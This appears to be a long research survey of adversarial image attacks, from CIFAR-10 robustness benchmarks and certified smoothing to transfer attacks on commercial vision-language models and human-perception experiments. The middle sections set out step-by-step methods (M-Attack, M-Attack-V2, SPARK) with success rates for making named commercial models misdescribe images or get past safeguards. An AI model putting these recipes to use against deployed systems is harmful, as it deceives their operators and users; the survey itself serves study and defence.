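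Another defence resized and padded each image by a random amount before classifying it. Its developers thought it computationally impossible to attack a large number of variants at once. Athalye and colleagues defeated it by averaging the gradient over a sample of variants at each step. PixelDefend first cleaned each image with a generative model, using a chain of calculations so long that gradients vanished when computed backwards through it. Substituting a simple approximation for the chain again gave usable gradients.

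| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as its developers reported it | Accuracy under Athalye and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 45.8% | 47% |

Adversarial training remained effective. Adding thermometer encoding made the network less robust than adversarial training alone, because the developers had trained the network against an attack that could not get past the encoding.

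Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of a masked gradient:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step one.
- An attacker who cannot see the gradient does better than one who can.
- Random guessing finds adversarial images that PGD misses.
- A larger ε does not help the attacker.
- An attacker with no limit at all sometimes fails, although turning every picture the same grey would be enough to succeed.

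Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Images computed on a different model cut its accuracy to 67%, while its developers' own white-box attack cut it only to 80%. A defence without these signs may still be unsound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it misses some cases.

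Athalye and colleagues therefore ask for adaptive attacks, designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. The attacker's job is easier because one successful attack refutes a defence, whereas the developer has to show that no attack can succeed.

### A standard attack and a leaderboard

Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and two evaluators may get different results. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. One raises the ordinary loss, while the other uses ratios between the model's raw scores, which stay the same if a defence multiplies every score by a hundred, as defensive distillation did. The third attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, alters square patches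 at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as still the standard tool.

RobustBench restricts which defences it accepts because a fixed attack can't adapt to all of them. According to the project's description, copied on Ecosyste.ms' *RobustBench* page, a model must have gradients that are not generally zero, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop while it classifies. Defences that break these rules often hinder only gradient-based attacks. The project also invites adaptive attacks on the models it lists, and ranks each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has shown for it.

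Some scores have fallen as a result. One network with an unusual internal design scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% after evaluators added perturbations computed on a related model. MeanSparse, an extra step that blocks small variations inside a trained network, raised the best model's AutoAttack score from 73.71% to 75.28%. Evaluators then attacked the modified model using a smooth approximation of that step, the same technique that had defeated thermometer encoding. Its accuracy fell to 73.10%, so MeanSparse shows no benefit once this attack is counted.

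In April 2026 the top entry was still Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% from 2024, and the leaderboard had no model published since. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it first. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher result that is not on the leaderboard, 74.97% under AutoAttack.

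| Year | What the developers used | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs as extra training data | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | A larger network and extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
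| 2025 | A large vision transformer and longer training | 95.76% | 74.97% |

### What raised the score

More training data has probably helped most. The 2020 network in the table scored 65.87% with extra photographs, and the same design scored 57.14% without them. Extra data helps partly because adversarially trained networks tend to memorise their training images, so their loss on those images keeps falling while their robustness on new images gets worse. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now produce millions more with diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step.

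Wu and colleagues varied the mix of real and generated images used to train one network. Under a 40-step PGD attack, the network scored 56.9% with real images alone, 73.8% with the best mix (90% generated images), and 73.6% with generated images alone. They then tried a larger network, which raised the score under AutoAttack from 71.31% to 72.17%, and three times as much training for the original network, which raised it to 72.52%. Combining the larger network with five times as much training set the record.

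Better methods have also helped, though less. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained the classifier on a diffusion model's images and also trained its internal activity to resemble the diffusion model's. This raised Wu and colleagues' smaller network from 71.31% to 72.03%, with the same 50 million images and amount of training.

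Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more of the same could go. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated images each, and fitted a formula to the losses. For perfect synthetic images it has the form

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + C

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. Larger networks shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but C remains however much anyone spends. They used the formula to balance N against D. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images, then beat an earlier one with 267 million by about one percentage point for the same computation.

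The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which they estimate would keep 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time busy for roughly 3,000 years. Their best model took a little over 10²¹ operations. The prediction extends the curve far beyond the data and assumes that training methods stay the same, so it is better evidence of how much computation the current approach needs than of what is possible.

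### Attacked images that people also get wrong

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the limit near 90% came partly from the test. AutoAttack had fooled their best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team labelled these attacked images, then the originals, and rated their confidence each time. On average, they were 25% less accurate on the attacked versions.

If people labelled all the other 7,371 images correctly, their average over the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the level the formula predicts. GPT-4, given the same images, would reach 85.31%. The human figure is generous because it assumes a perfect score on the images that nobody checked, and because AutoAttack aimed its perturbations at the network, not at people. Three colleagues are also a very small sample.

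They classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid because too few labellers recognised the original category. Some of these no longer showed anything clear, but 39% looked convincingly like something else, and most labellers made the same mistake as the network. A robust network ignores most patterns that look like noise, so the attacker has to change features that people also use to recognise the image. At this resolution, a change of 8 brightness levels is sometimes enough to do that, and the original label is then wrong.

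### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training makes models worse at classifying ordinary images. Papers on defences rarely show by how much, because they seldom report the same network's accuracy without the defence. Bunzel worked this out for 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench. Their accuracy on ordinary images averaged 87.5%, 12.0 percentage points below the best ordinary model and 7.6 below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Where Bunzel could match the design exactly, the gap was 7.9 points. On ImageNet the gap averaged 8.5 points, even though the attacker there may change each pixel value by only 4 levels.

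The most robust models lose less accuracy, but the loss still matters in practice. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network mislabels 632 of the 10,000 unaltered test images, compared with about 50 for the best ordinary model. A company that expects few attacks might reasonably prefer the ordinary model.

Ilyas and colleagues' work suggests that adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images because it discourages a network from using faint patterns that help classify them. Many developers adjust the balance between clean and robust accuracy with TRADES, a training loss that adds a penalty, weighted by β, when a small perturbation changes the model's output. As Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%. Robust accuracy was highest at β = 3, and beyond that both declined.

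### Guarantees from random noise

Certified robustness is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the model's answer, whereas AutoAttack can only show that four attacks failed. The most widely used way to get such a proof for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

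The software makes many copies of an image and adds different random noise to each. It draws the noise for every pixel value from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The classifier labels each copy, and the most common label is the answer. If an attacker changes the original slightly, the distribution of noisy copies also shifts slightly. The old and new distributions overlap enough to limit how much the vote can change.

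Cohen and colleagues calculated that amount. Let p_A be the share of noisy copies that get the winning label and p_B the share that get the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. A perturbation with L2 norm r can lower the winner's position by at most r/σ and raise the runner-up's by at most r/σ. The two meet when r reaches

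R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

No attack that changes the image by less than this radius can change the answer. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

An L2 norm of 0.64 is a small perturbation. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, it changes each value by about 0.0017, or 0.42 of a brightness level. An attacker could also concentrate it on a single value, changing that value by 163 levels.

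The exact shares are unknown, so the software estimates them. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies to pick the likely winner and another 10,000 to compute a lower bound on its share, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high. If the bound is below one half, the classifier abstains. Otherwise, the runner-up can have at most the remaining share, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

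Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower bound is only 0.9993, which gives a radius of 0.80 at the σ of 0.25 used there. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels is a change with an L2 norm of 1.74, so a certificate from this set-up can't cover the benchmark's full attack. More noise would extend the radius, but the classifier has to recognise the picture through it. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically shifts each value by over 100 levels before clipping. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier does poorly on such images. Developers therefore train the classifier on noisy pictures, or use a diffusion model to remove the noise first.

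Certified results are still well below the scores that models achieve against known attacks. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list has one model with a proof for the full limit of 8 levels. The proof uses a different method, which calculates the range of scores that all the allowed perturbations could produce and checks that the correct label always scores highest. It covers 32.24% of test images, and the model's clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the proof misses very little of its robustness, and the certified result is low because the model itself is weak.

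Smoothing does better under other limits on the perturbation. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares methods under the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. The best earlier method certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at a radius of 3. Standard smoothing may run the classifier thousands of times for one image. The paper's new method replaces much of this sampling with direct calculation. It is nearly ten times as fast as standard smoothing and certifies more images.

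### Changes outside the limit

A certificate covers a stated norm and radius, and adversarial training works best against the kind of perturbation used in training. One network trained against L-infinity attacks scored 70.7% under the usual L-infinity limit. At an L2 limit of 0.5, it scored 69.8%, while the best model trained for that limit in 2023 scored 85.0%. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models under three norms and reports that this exposed worst-case failures that don't show up in a single-norm score.

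Robustness to small perturbations may not help with everyday changes either. RobustBench's developers tested four networks on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does, however, help on average across many types of image damage. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that leading models are also vulnerable to shifts and rotations. Neither a score at 8 levels nor a small L2 certificate covers a recoloured car or a sticker on a sign. Researchers have developed perceptual adversarial training and certified patch defences for such changes.

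### Does the benchmark still measure progress?

How much a CIFAR-10 robustness score matters depends on why the defence is being tested. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives several reasons to test defences, including protecting against a real attacker and measuring how far machines differ from people. The score is weak evidence of protection against a real attacker. Gilmer and colleagues could find no real attacker whose altered image had to be indistinguishable from the original, and few systems sort tiny pictures into ten categories.

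The CIFAR-10 benchmark is useful for research because its rules are exact. *Position* (2025), an essay subtitled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, calls small perturbations a "toy" problem on which progress has still been slow, often because of poor evaluations. It argues that the field has since moved to language models, where attacks and defences are harder to define, solve and evaluate. That difficulty is a reason to keep a simple benchmark, and Huang and colleagues still used this one as a main test in 2026.

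Two recent proposals would change how researchers report the score. Bunzel wants every paper on a defence to state how much clean accuracy the defence loses compared with an ordinary model. Bartoldson and colleagues want to remove images that an attack has made invalid. Without those 727 images, their model's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and their estimate of the human score rises from 90.46% to 96.46%. Ambiguous images are therefore a reason not to expect 100%, but they don't explain the gap between the best defences and people, which stays at about 17 percentage points.

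## Small perturbations against commercial vision-language models

Unlike a classifier, a vision-language model such as GPT-6 or Claude answers in free text, so it has no single score for "panda" that an attacker could lower. The companies that sell these models also keep the weights secret, so an attacker can't compute the gradient. Researchers avoid both problems by attacking an earlier stage, where the model converts the picture into numbers.

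Vision-language models typically have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers called embeddings, a projector converts these into the same form as the language model's word inputs, and the language model writes the answer. Encoders give similar embeddings to pictures with similar content. If a photograph of a tank has the embedding of an ambulance, the language model will probably describe an ambulance, because the embedding is its only information about the picture. Researchers have used perturbed images both to make models misdescribe pictures and to get past their safeguards.

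### Making one picture resemble another to an encoder

The attacker starts with a source image x_s, which people will see, and a target image x_t, which shows what the model should describe. They also need some public encoders E₁ to E_M as surrogates. The usual choice is CLIP, a family of encoders trained on pictures and their captions. Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, write the standard method as

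δ* = argmax_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} (1/M) Σᵢ sim(Eᵢ(x_s + δ), Eᵢ(x_t))

Here sim measures how alike two embeddings are, usually by cosine similarity. The search works like PGD, except that each step raises the average similarity to the target instead of the loss. With three surrogates, a change that raises only one encoder's similarity by 0.3 raises the average by 0.1, while the same gain on all three raises it by 0.3. The search therefore tends to find changes that affect all the encoders, and these are more likely to work on an unknown one.

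Papers on these attacks call them black-box. But the attacker needs no queries to make the image, so they are closer to no-box attacks.

### Why the images transfer

As with classifiers, shared faint patterns probably explain the transfer, because developers train encoders of similar design on overlapping collections of web pictures and captions. Outsiders can check this only for public models. In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) added perturbations of up to 16 brightness levels to personal photographs so that a model would refuse questions such as how old someone is. They made the perturbations using the open model BLIP-2 and changed 93% of its answers to such questions. The same images changed 54% of answers from InstructBLIP and 37% from MiniGPT-4, which reuse BLIP-2's image encoder, but only 10% from LLaVA-1.5, which has a different one.

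An encoder's training and design both seem to affect how well perturbations transfer to it. Most modern encoders cut the picture into a grid of square patches, often 14, 16 or 32 pixels wide. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations for 1,000 images on a CLIP encoder with 32-pixel patches, then measured how similar the perturbed images were to their targets on other encoders. The similarity was 0.58 on another CLIP encoder with 32-pixel patches, and 0.31 and 0.49 on two with 14-pixel patches. It was only 0.12 to 0.27 on three DINOv2 encoders, which also use 14-pixel patches but were trained on pictures without captions.

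The best surrogates also depend on the commercial model. Attacks using two CLIP encoders with 32-pixel patches succeeded 70% of the time on Claude 3.7, compared with 6% for two encoders with 14-pixel patches. On GPT-4o, the 14-pixel pair did better, with a success rate of 94% compared with 79%. An attacker who doesn't know the target's encoder is therefore better off using a mixed set of surrogates.

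### M-Attack: matching random crops

Until 2025 these attacks often failed against commercial models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, found that the failed perturbations contained little recognisable detail from the target, so the models ignored or misread them. Their method, M-Attack, matches random parts of the pictures instead of the whole:

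1. Cut a random rectangle out of the current source image and enlarge it to the size the encoders expect.
2. Do the same with the target image.
3. Compute the average similarity of the two crops across three CLIP encoders.
4. Change the source pixels slightly to raise the similarity, and bring back any value that is more than 16 levels from the original.
5. Repeat with new crops, typically 300 times.

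Every region of the source has to resemble the target at some point, so the perturbation builds up details of the target across the whole picture. The 16-level limit is twice that of the CIFAR-10 benchmark.

Researchers judge success by having the attacked model describe both the altered image and the target image. A second language model then scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. With a success threshold of 0.3, M-Attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

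### A steadier version

In M-Attack-V2, Zhao and colleagues fixed a weakness in M-Attack's search. They found that the gradients M-Attack computed for successive crops were almost unrelated, even where the crops overlapped, so each step partly undid the previous one. This happened because shifting a crop by a few pixels changes what falls into each patch, which changes the encoder's calculations throughout.

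M-Attack-V2 averages the slopes from ten crops before each step. If the slopes from single crops have variance σ², and the errors of different crops have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of an average over K crops is at most

σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ²

With K = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the variance is 0.1σ² + 0.09σ² = 0.19σ², less than a fifth of the variance for one crop. The new version also replaces the drastic crops of the target with milder ones, adds two similar pictures as extra targets, applies momentum and uses four CLIP encoders with three patch sizes. A version with two crops takes 24 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card, compared with 22 for M-Attack.

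Zhao and colleagues tested both methods on commercial models, with a limit of 16 levels and the same success threshold of 0.3. They used 100 image pairs, then 1,000 pairs for every model except Claude.

| Model | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 28% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 26% | 52% |
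| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 87% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 72% | 88% |

The larger test is more reliable, because with 100 pairs chance alone can easily move a rate by several points. A separate test of M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna at 16 levels gave 58% instead of 76%. M-Attack-V2 still beat the earlier version on every model in both tests.

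Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. M-Attack's success rate fell from 98% of images against GPT-5 to 40% against GPT-6 Astra, with both models set to low reasoning effort. M-Attack-V2's success rate rose from 67% against Claude 3.7 to 97% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. Different language models judged the older and newer results, so the comparison is rough, but a different judge is unlikely to explain such large changes in opposite directions.

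More reasoning doesn't seem to help much either. The language model can reason only about what the encoder passes on. M-Attack-V2 scored between 96% and 100% on GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and 98% on OpenAI's o3, which reasons about images. In some cases o3's output mentioned suspicious marks in the picture but still described the target.

### Other attacks from 2026

More elaborate attacks are not always stronger. *SGHA-Attack*, by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), generates several pictures of the target from a written description and matches them at several layers of the encoder, not just the last. They report better transfer than earlier methods. But when Zhao and colleagues ran the published code on their six commercial models, it succeeded on only 1% to 4% of images. This was not a full test of the method, because the generated pictures were unavailable and they used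 the single target image instead.

Other researchers have tried to avoid running a new search for every image. In *DarkLLM*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to turn a written instruction into an embedding, which a second network uses to produce the perturbation. The same system can attack models that describe pictures and models that outline the objects in them.

In November 2026, Shahgir and colleagues combined the usual search for a perturbation with a trained generator, SPARK. Attacks normally start from random noise, which contains no information about the source or target image. SPARK instead produces a perturbation from the source image and the target's embeddings, then refines it by running the same network several times, usually four. It was trained on 50,400 pairs of images. The attacker can use the resulting perturbation as it is or as the starting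 point for a search.

On six open models, with a stricter success threshold of 0.5, PRAFAttack, a strong method from May 2026, had a 61.6% success rate after 300 steps from random noise. Starting from SPARK's perturbation, it reached 63.4% after 50 steps and 69.0% after 300. SPARK's perturbations alone reached 53.4% with less than a hundredth of PRAFAttack's computation. However, training SPARK's generator takes so much computation that, with a stronger set of five surrogates, an attacker would have to alter about 22,000 images before the computation saved made up for the training.

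Across 3,000 pairs, SPARK also raised PRAFAttack's success rate against three commercial models, from 26.2% to 30.6% on GPT-6.1 Sol, from 59.9% to 63.9% on Claude Opus 5.5, and from 38.5% to 44.6% on Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 4 Argon belongs to Google's current generation, so these attacks work on at least one current flagship. Neither Shahgir's team nor Zhao's tested GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest public models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

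### When the encoder is public

An attacker who knows which encoder a product uses doesn't have to rely on transfer. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (August 2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, argue that this is realistic because many capable models are public. Their attack computes gradients through the image encoder alone. In the four small open models they tested, the encoder holds 1.6% to 18% of the weights, so this takes much less memory and computation than attacking the whole model.

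The experiment paired 1,000 source images with random targets and ran 50 steps for each. At a limit of about 13 brightness levels, the targeted attack succeeded on 41% of images for Granite-Vision, 26% for FastVLM, 9% for Qwen2.5-VL and 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision. Raising the limit to 51 levels, a fifth of the full brightness range, greatly increased the success rate only for Qwen2.5-VL, to 25%. The untargeted attack, which pushes the embedding away from the original in any direction, succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model at 13 levels, including Phi-3.5-Vision, on which the targeted attack rarely worked.

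The white-box attack that Zini and colleagues ran on small models did worse than M-Attack-V2 against most commercial models. However, they used a simpler search, with fewer steps and no random crops, and a different judge. Their low targeted success rates are therefore weak evidence that the commercial models are robust.

### When does a description count as a success?

All these rates depend on how similar two descriptions must be to count as a match. Shahgir and colleagues' instructions to their judge define a score of 0.3 to 0.5 as "same general theme but different descriptions". With a threshold of 0.3, a caption about a cat on a sofa might therefore count as a match when the target showed a dog on a rug. The instructions also allow a high score if one description contains extra information, so a caption that mentions both the source and the target could pass.

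Keyword matching is a stricter test than the similarity score. People wrote a few keywords for each of Zhao and colleagues' 100 main target images, and a language model checked how many of them each description matched. Against GPT-6 Astra, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 60% of images by the similarity score. At least half the keywords matched for 50% of images, and all of them matched for only 20%. Against Claude Sonnet 5.5, the attack succeeded on 97% of images by the similarity score, and all the keywords matched for 48%.

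Descriptions rarely pass the lenient threshold by chance, since AttackVLM, an older method that hardly works on these models, passed it on only 0% to 5% of images. The loosest keyword test is less reliable, because AttackVLM matched at least a quarter of the keywords on 11% to 18% of images.

Measured success rates also depend on the judge. Shahgir and colleagues had two language models score the same descriptions from the six open models. With a threshold of 0.5, PRAFAttack's success rate on one set of images was 72.6% when judged by Qwen3.8-27B and 82.4% when judged by GPT-6.1 Terra. On a harder set, the rates were 53.6% and 68.6%. The judges ranked the descriptions by similarity in nearly the same order, but GPT-6.1 Terra gave higher scores. Comparisons between attacks scored by the same judge are therefore more reliable than the rates themselves.

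There is strong evidence that images with small perturbations make commercial models describe the wrong thing, but weaker evidence that an attacker can choose exactly what the model writes. An attacker would need that control to make a model report a particular product, but may not need it to keep a picture out of a search.

### Are changes of 16 levels still invisible?

Zhao and colleagues showed people 50 images, half of them altered by M-Attack-V2, and asked them to label each as altered or clean. The viewers knew that some images were altered but had no originals for comparison. At a limit of 16 levels, they spotted 42% of the altered images and wrongly suspected 2% of the clean ones, for an average accuracy of 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. At 8 levels, they spotted 27.4% and wrongly suspected 6.9%, for an average of about 60%. Under these conditions, viewers missed many of the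 altered images, but the perturbations as a group were not imperceptible.

Smaller perturbations are harder to see but also less effective, as the success rates of M-Attack-V2 show:

| Limit per pixel value | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | 13% | 20% | 19% | 57% | 20% |
| 8 levels | 44% | 51% | 49% | 98% | 69% |
| 16 levels | 68% | 64% | 58% | 100% | 94% |

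PRAFAttack's success rate on the six open models fell more, from 61.6% at a limit of 16 levels to 22.5% at 8. Starting from a SPARK perturbation made for the smaller limit raised it only to 25.4%. An attacker who needs the change to be very hard to see is therefore much less likely to succeed against most of these models.

People notice some attacks more than others, even under the same limit. In a second study, ten people saw 40 images, all altered by up to 16 levels, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images made by AnyAttack, another method, but about 30% of those made by M-Attack or M-Attack-V2. AnyAttack changed pixel values by about 14 levels on average and M-Attack-V2 by about 10, which may partly explain the difference.

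### Defences

The simplest defence is to process every image before it reaches the encoder, in the hope of destroying the perturbation. Zhao and colleagues tried JPEG compression and DiffPure, which adds noise to the picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. The more noise it adds, the more of the picture the diffusion model has to redraw. They tested both against M-Attack-V2 on older models, at 16 levels:

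| Processing | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| DiffPure, light | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| DiffPure, strong | 7% | 6% | 8% |

JPEG compression barely weakened the attacks except on Gemini, perhaps because M-Attack-V2 builds its perturbations to survive cropping and resizing, so they don't depend on exact pixel values. Strong purification stopped nearly all the attacks, but Zhao and colleagues note that it comes close to generating a new picture. It could alter small print or a face that an honest user wants described, and they did not measure this effect. The attacker also hadn't prepared for purification, and Athalye and colleagues' work on earlier defences suggests that one who had could do better.

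Developers can also make the encoder robust through adversarial training. In 2024 Christian Schlarmann and colleagues retrained CLIP's image encoder so that an attacked picture kept nearly the same embedding as the original. This directly counters the standard attack, which works by moving the embedding. The new encoder can replace the old one without retraining the language model. However, they trained it against changes of up to 2 or 4 levels, far below the 16 that M-Attack allows.

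## Do people really see no difference? Experiments with small perturbations

Papers on small perturbations often say that the altered image looks unchanged to people. Few of them test this, and the claim can mean any of three things:

- People don't notice the change. They can't tell that anyone has altered the image.
- People don't lean towards the attacker's label. Asked which of two altered photographs of a vase looks more like a cat, they choose at random.
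- People don't name the wrong object. Asked what the picture shows, they still answer "vase".

Someone may see grain all over a photograph and still call it a vase, or may lean slightly towards "cat" without noticing any difference. Noticing a change, naming a different object and leaning slightly towards another label are therefore separate effects, and a result on one is weak evidence about the other two.

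### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether people lean towards the attacker's label. In one experiment they altered two copies of a photograph, for example of an omelette, so that neural networks would classify one as a cat and the other as a truck. Participants saw the copies side by side for as long as they liked and had to pick the one that looked more like a cat. Both copies show the same omelette, so the omelette can't guide the choice, and even a very weak effect of the perturbation might show in what participants pick.

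The researchers computed the perturbations on six networks, with limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels out of 255. They made the perturbations robust to rotation and rescaling because participants worked online on screens of different sizes. Each person answered 104 questions. Eight of these were checks with an obvious answer, and the researchers excluded people who failed them.

| Copies on the screen | Participants | Choices that matched the networks (95% interval, all four limits together) |
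|---|---|---|
| A cat photograph pushed towards "cat", and the same photograph pushed away from it | 389 | 53% to 55% |
| Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 55% to 57% |
| Another object pushed towards "cat", and the same object pushed towards "truck" | 389 | 55% to 57% |

Cats and trucks are examples here, as each experiment used four sets of categories. The researchers ran three versions because each has a weakness. Pushing a cat photograph towards "cat" might just sharpen it. Mirroring the perturbation keeps its size and statistics but breaks its alignment with the picture, which removes most of its effect on networks. People found the aligned copies more distorted than the mirrored ones, though a further control indicated that they weren't choosing on that basis. In the cat-and-truck version, people answered differently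 about the same pair depending on which category the question named, which a general preference for the more distorted copy can't explain. However, the question in that version hardly makes sense when the photograph shows neither category, such as a picture of an omelette.

The effect was very small, but it was reliable in all three versions even at 2 levels, and it grew with the size of the perturbation. In the cat-and-truck version at 2 levels, people's choices matched the attack 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations. If all 96 of one person's real questions had used that limit, 52% would be about 50 matching answers, and chance would give 48. In one person that difference would be indistinguishable from luck, and it shows up only in the average over hundreds of people.

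A choice rate above 50% doesn't mean that anyone mistook an omelette for a cat, because the question forced people to pick one of two pictures. In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), two members of the team say that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary and that people still see the original object clearly. When participants classified single images instead, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels.

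The choice rate also doesn't show whether people noticed the perturbation, because both an unnoticed perturbation and a plainly visible one can influence a guess. Elsayed and Mozer describe their example at 16 levels as "more obviously manipulated" than the one at 2.

The results suggest that people are slightly sensitive to some of the patterns that mislead networks. In a further experiment with 396 people, Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from two kinds of network at 16 levels. People chose perturbations from self-attention networks, which compare distant parts of an image directly, more often than those from convolutional networks, which build up from small neighbourhoods. The preferred perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely. This makes it harder to separate Ilyas and colleagues' useful but fragile patterns from the features that people use.

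Other researchers have asked people to guess which label a machine gave an image. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could do this for many kinds of adversarial image, including patterns like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found only weak agreement between people and machines, which fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answers. They attribute much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Guessing a machine's label correctly does not mean that a person was fooled into seeing the same object.

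### Getting people to name the wrong object

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) made the task harder by showing 38 participants each picture for only 63 or 71 thousandths of a second. Ten flashes of random black-and-white patterns followed, to interrupt further visual processing. Participants then pressed a button for one of two categories, such as cat or dog. The researchers computed the perturbations on ten networks, adding a layer that imitated the blurring of the eye. They changed pixel values by up to 32 levels, which they intended to be noticeable.

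People made more errors on these images than on the same images with the perturbation flipped upside down. Veerabadran and colleagues, who also report the experiment, put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. The flipped version serves as a control because any strong noise makes a briefly shown picture harder to recognise.

Elsayed and colleagues also asked people to choose between "cat" and "dog" for pictures that showed neither, such as an aeroplane altered by 40 levels to resemble a dog. People picked the attacker's category more than half the time. The bias was clear in their faster answers but not in the slowest third.

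With unlimited time, people generally named the right object. A later test without a time limit still found slightly more errors on adversarial cats and dogs (13.5%) than on the control (8.9%). Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbation may have partly hidden details people needed, so the brief-viewing result may not be entirely due to features of the wrong animal.

Perturbations had much larger effects on people when researchers designed them using adversarially trained networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 participants each picture for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. At the main perturbation limit, an L2 norm of 30 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original picture. When the researchers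 aimed for a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect.

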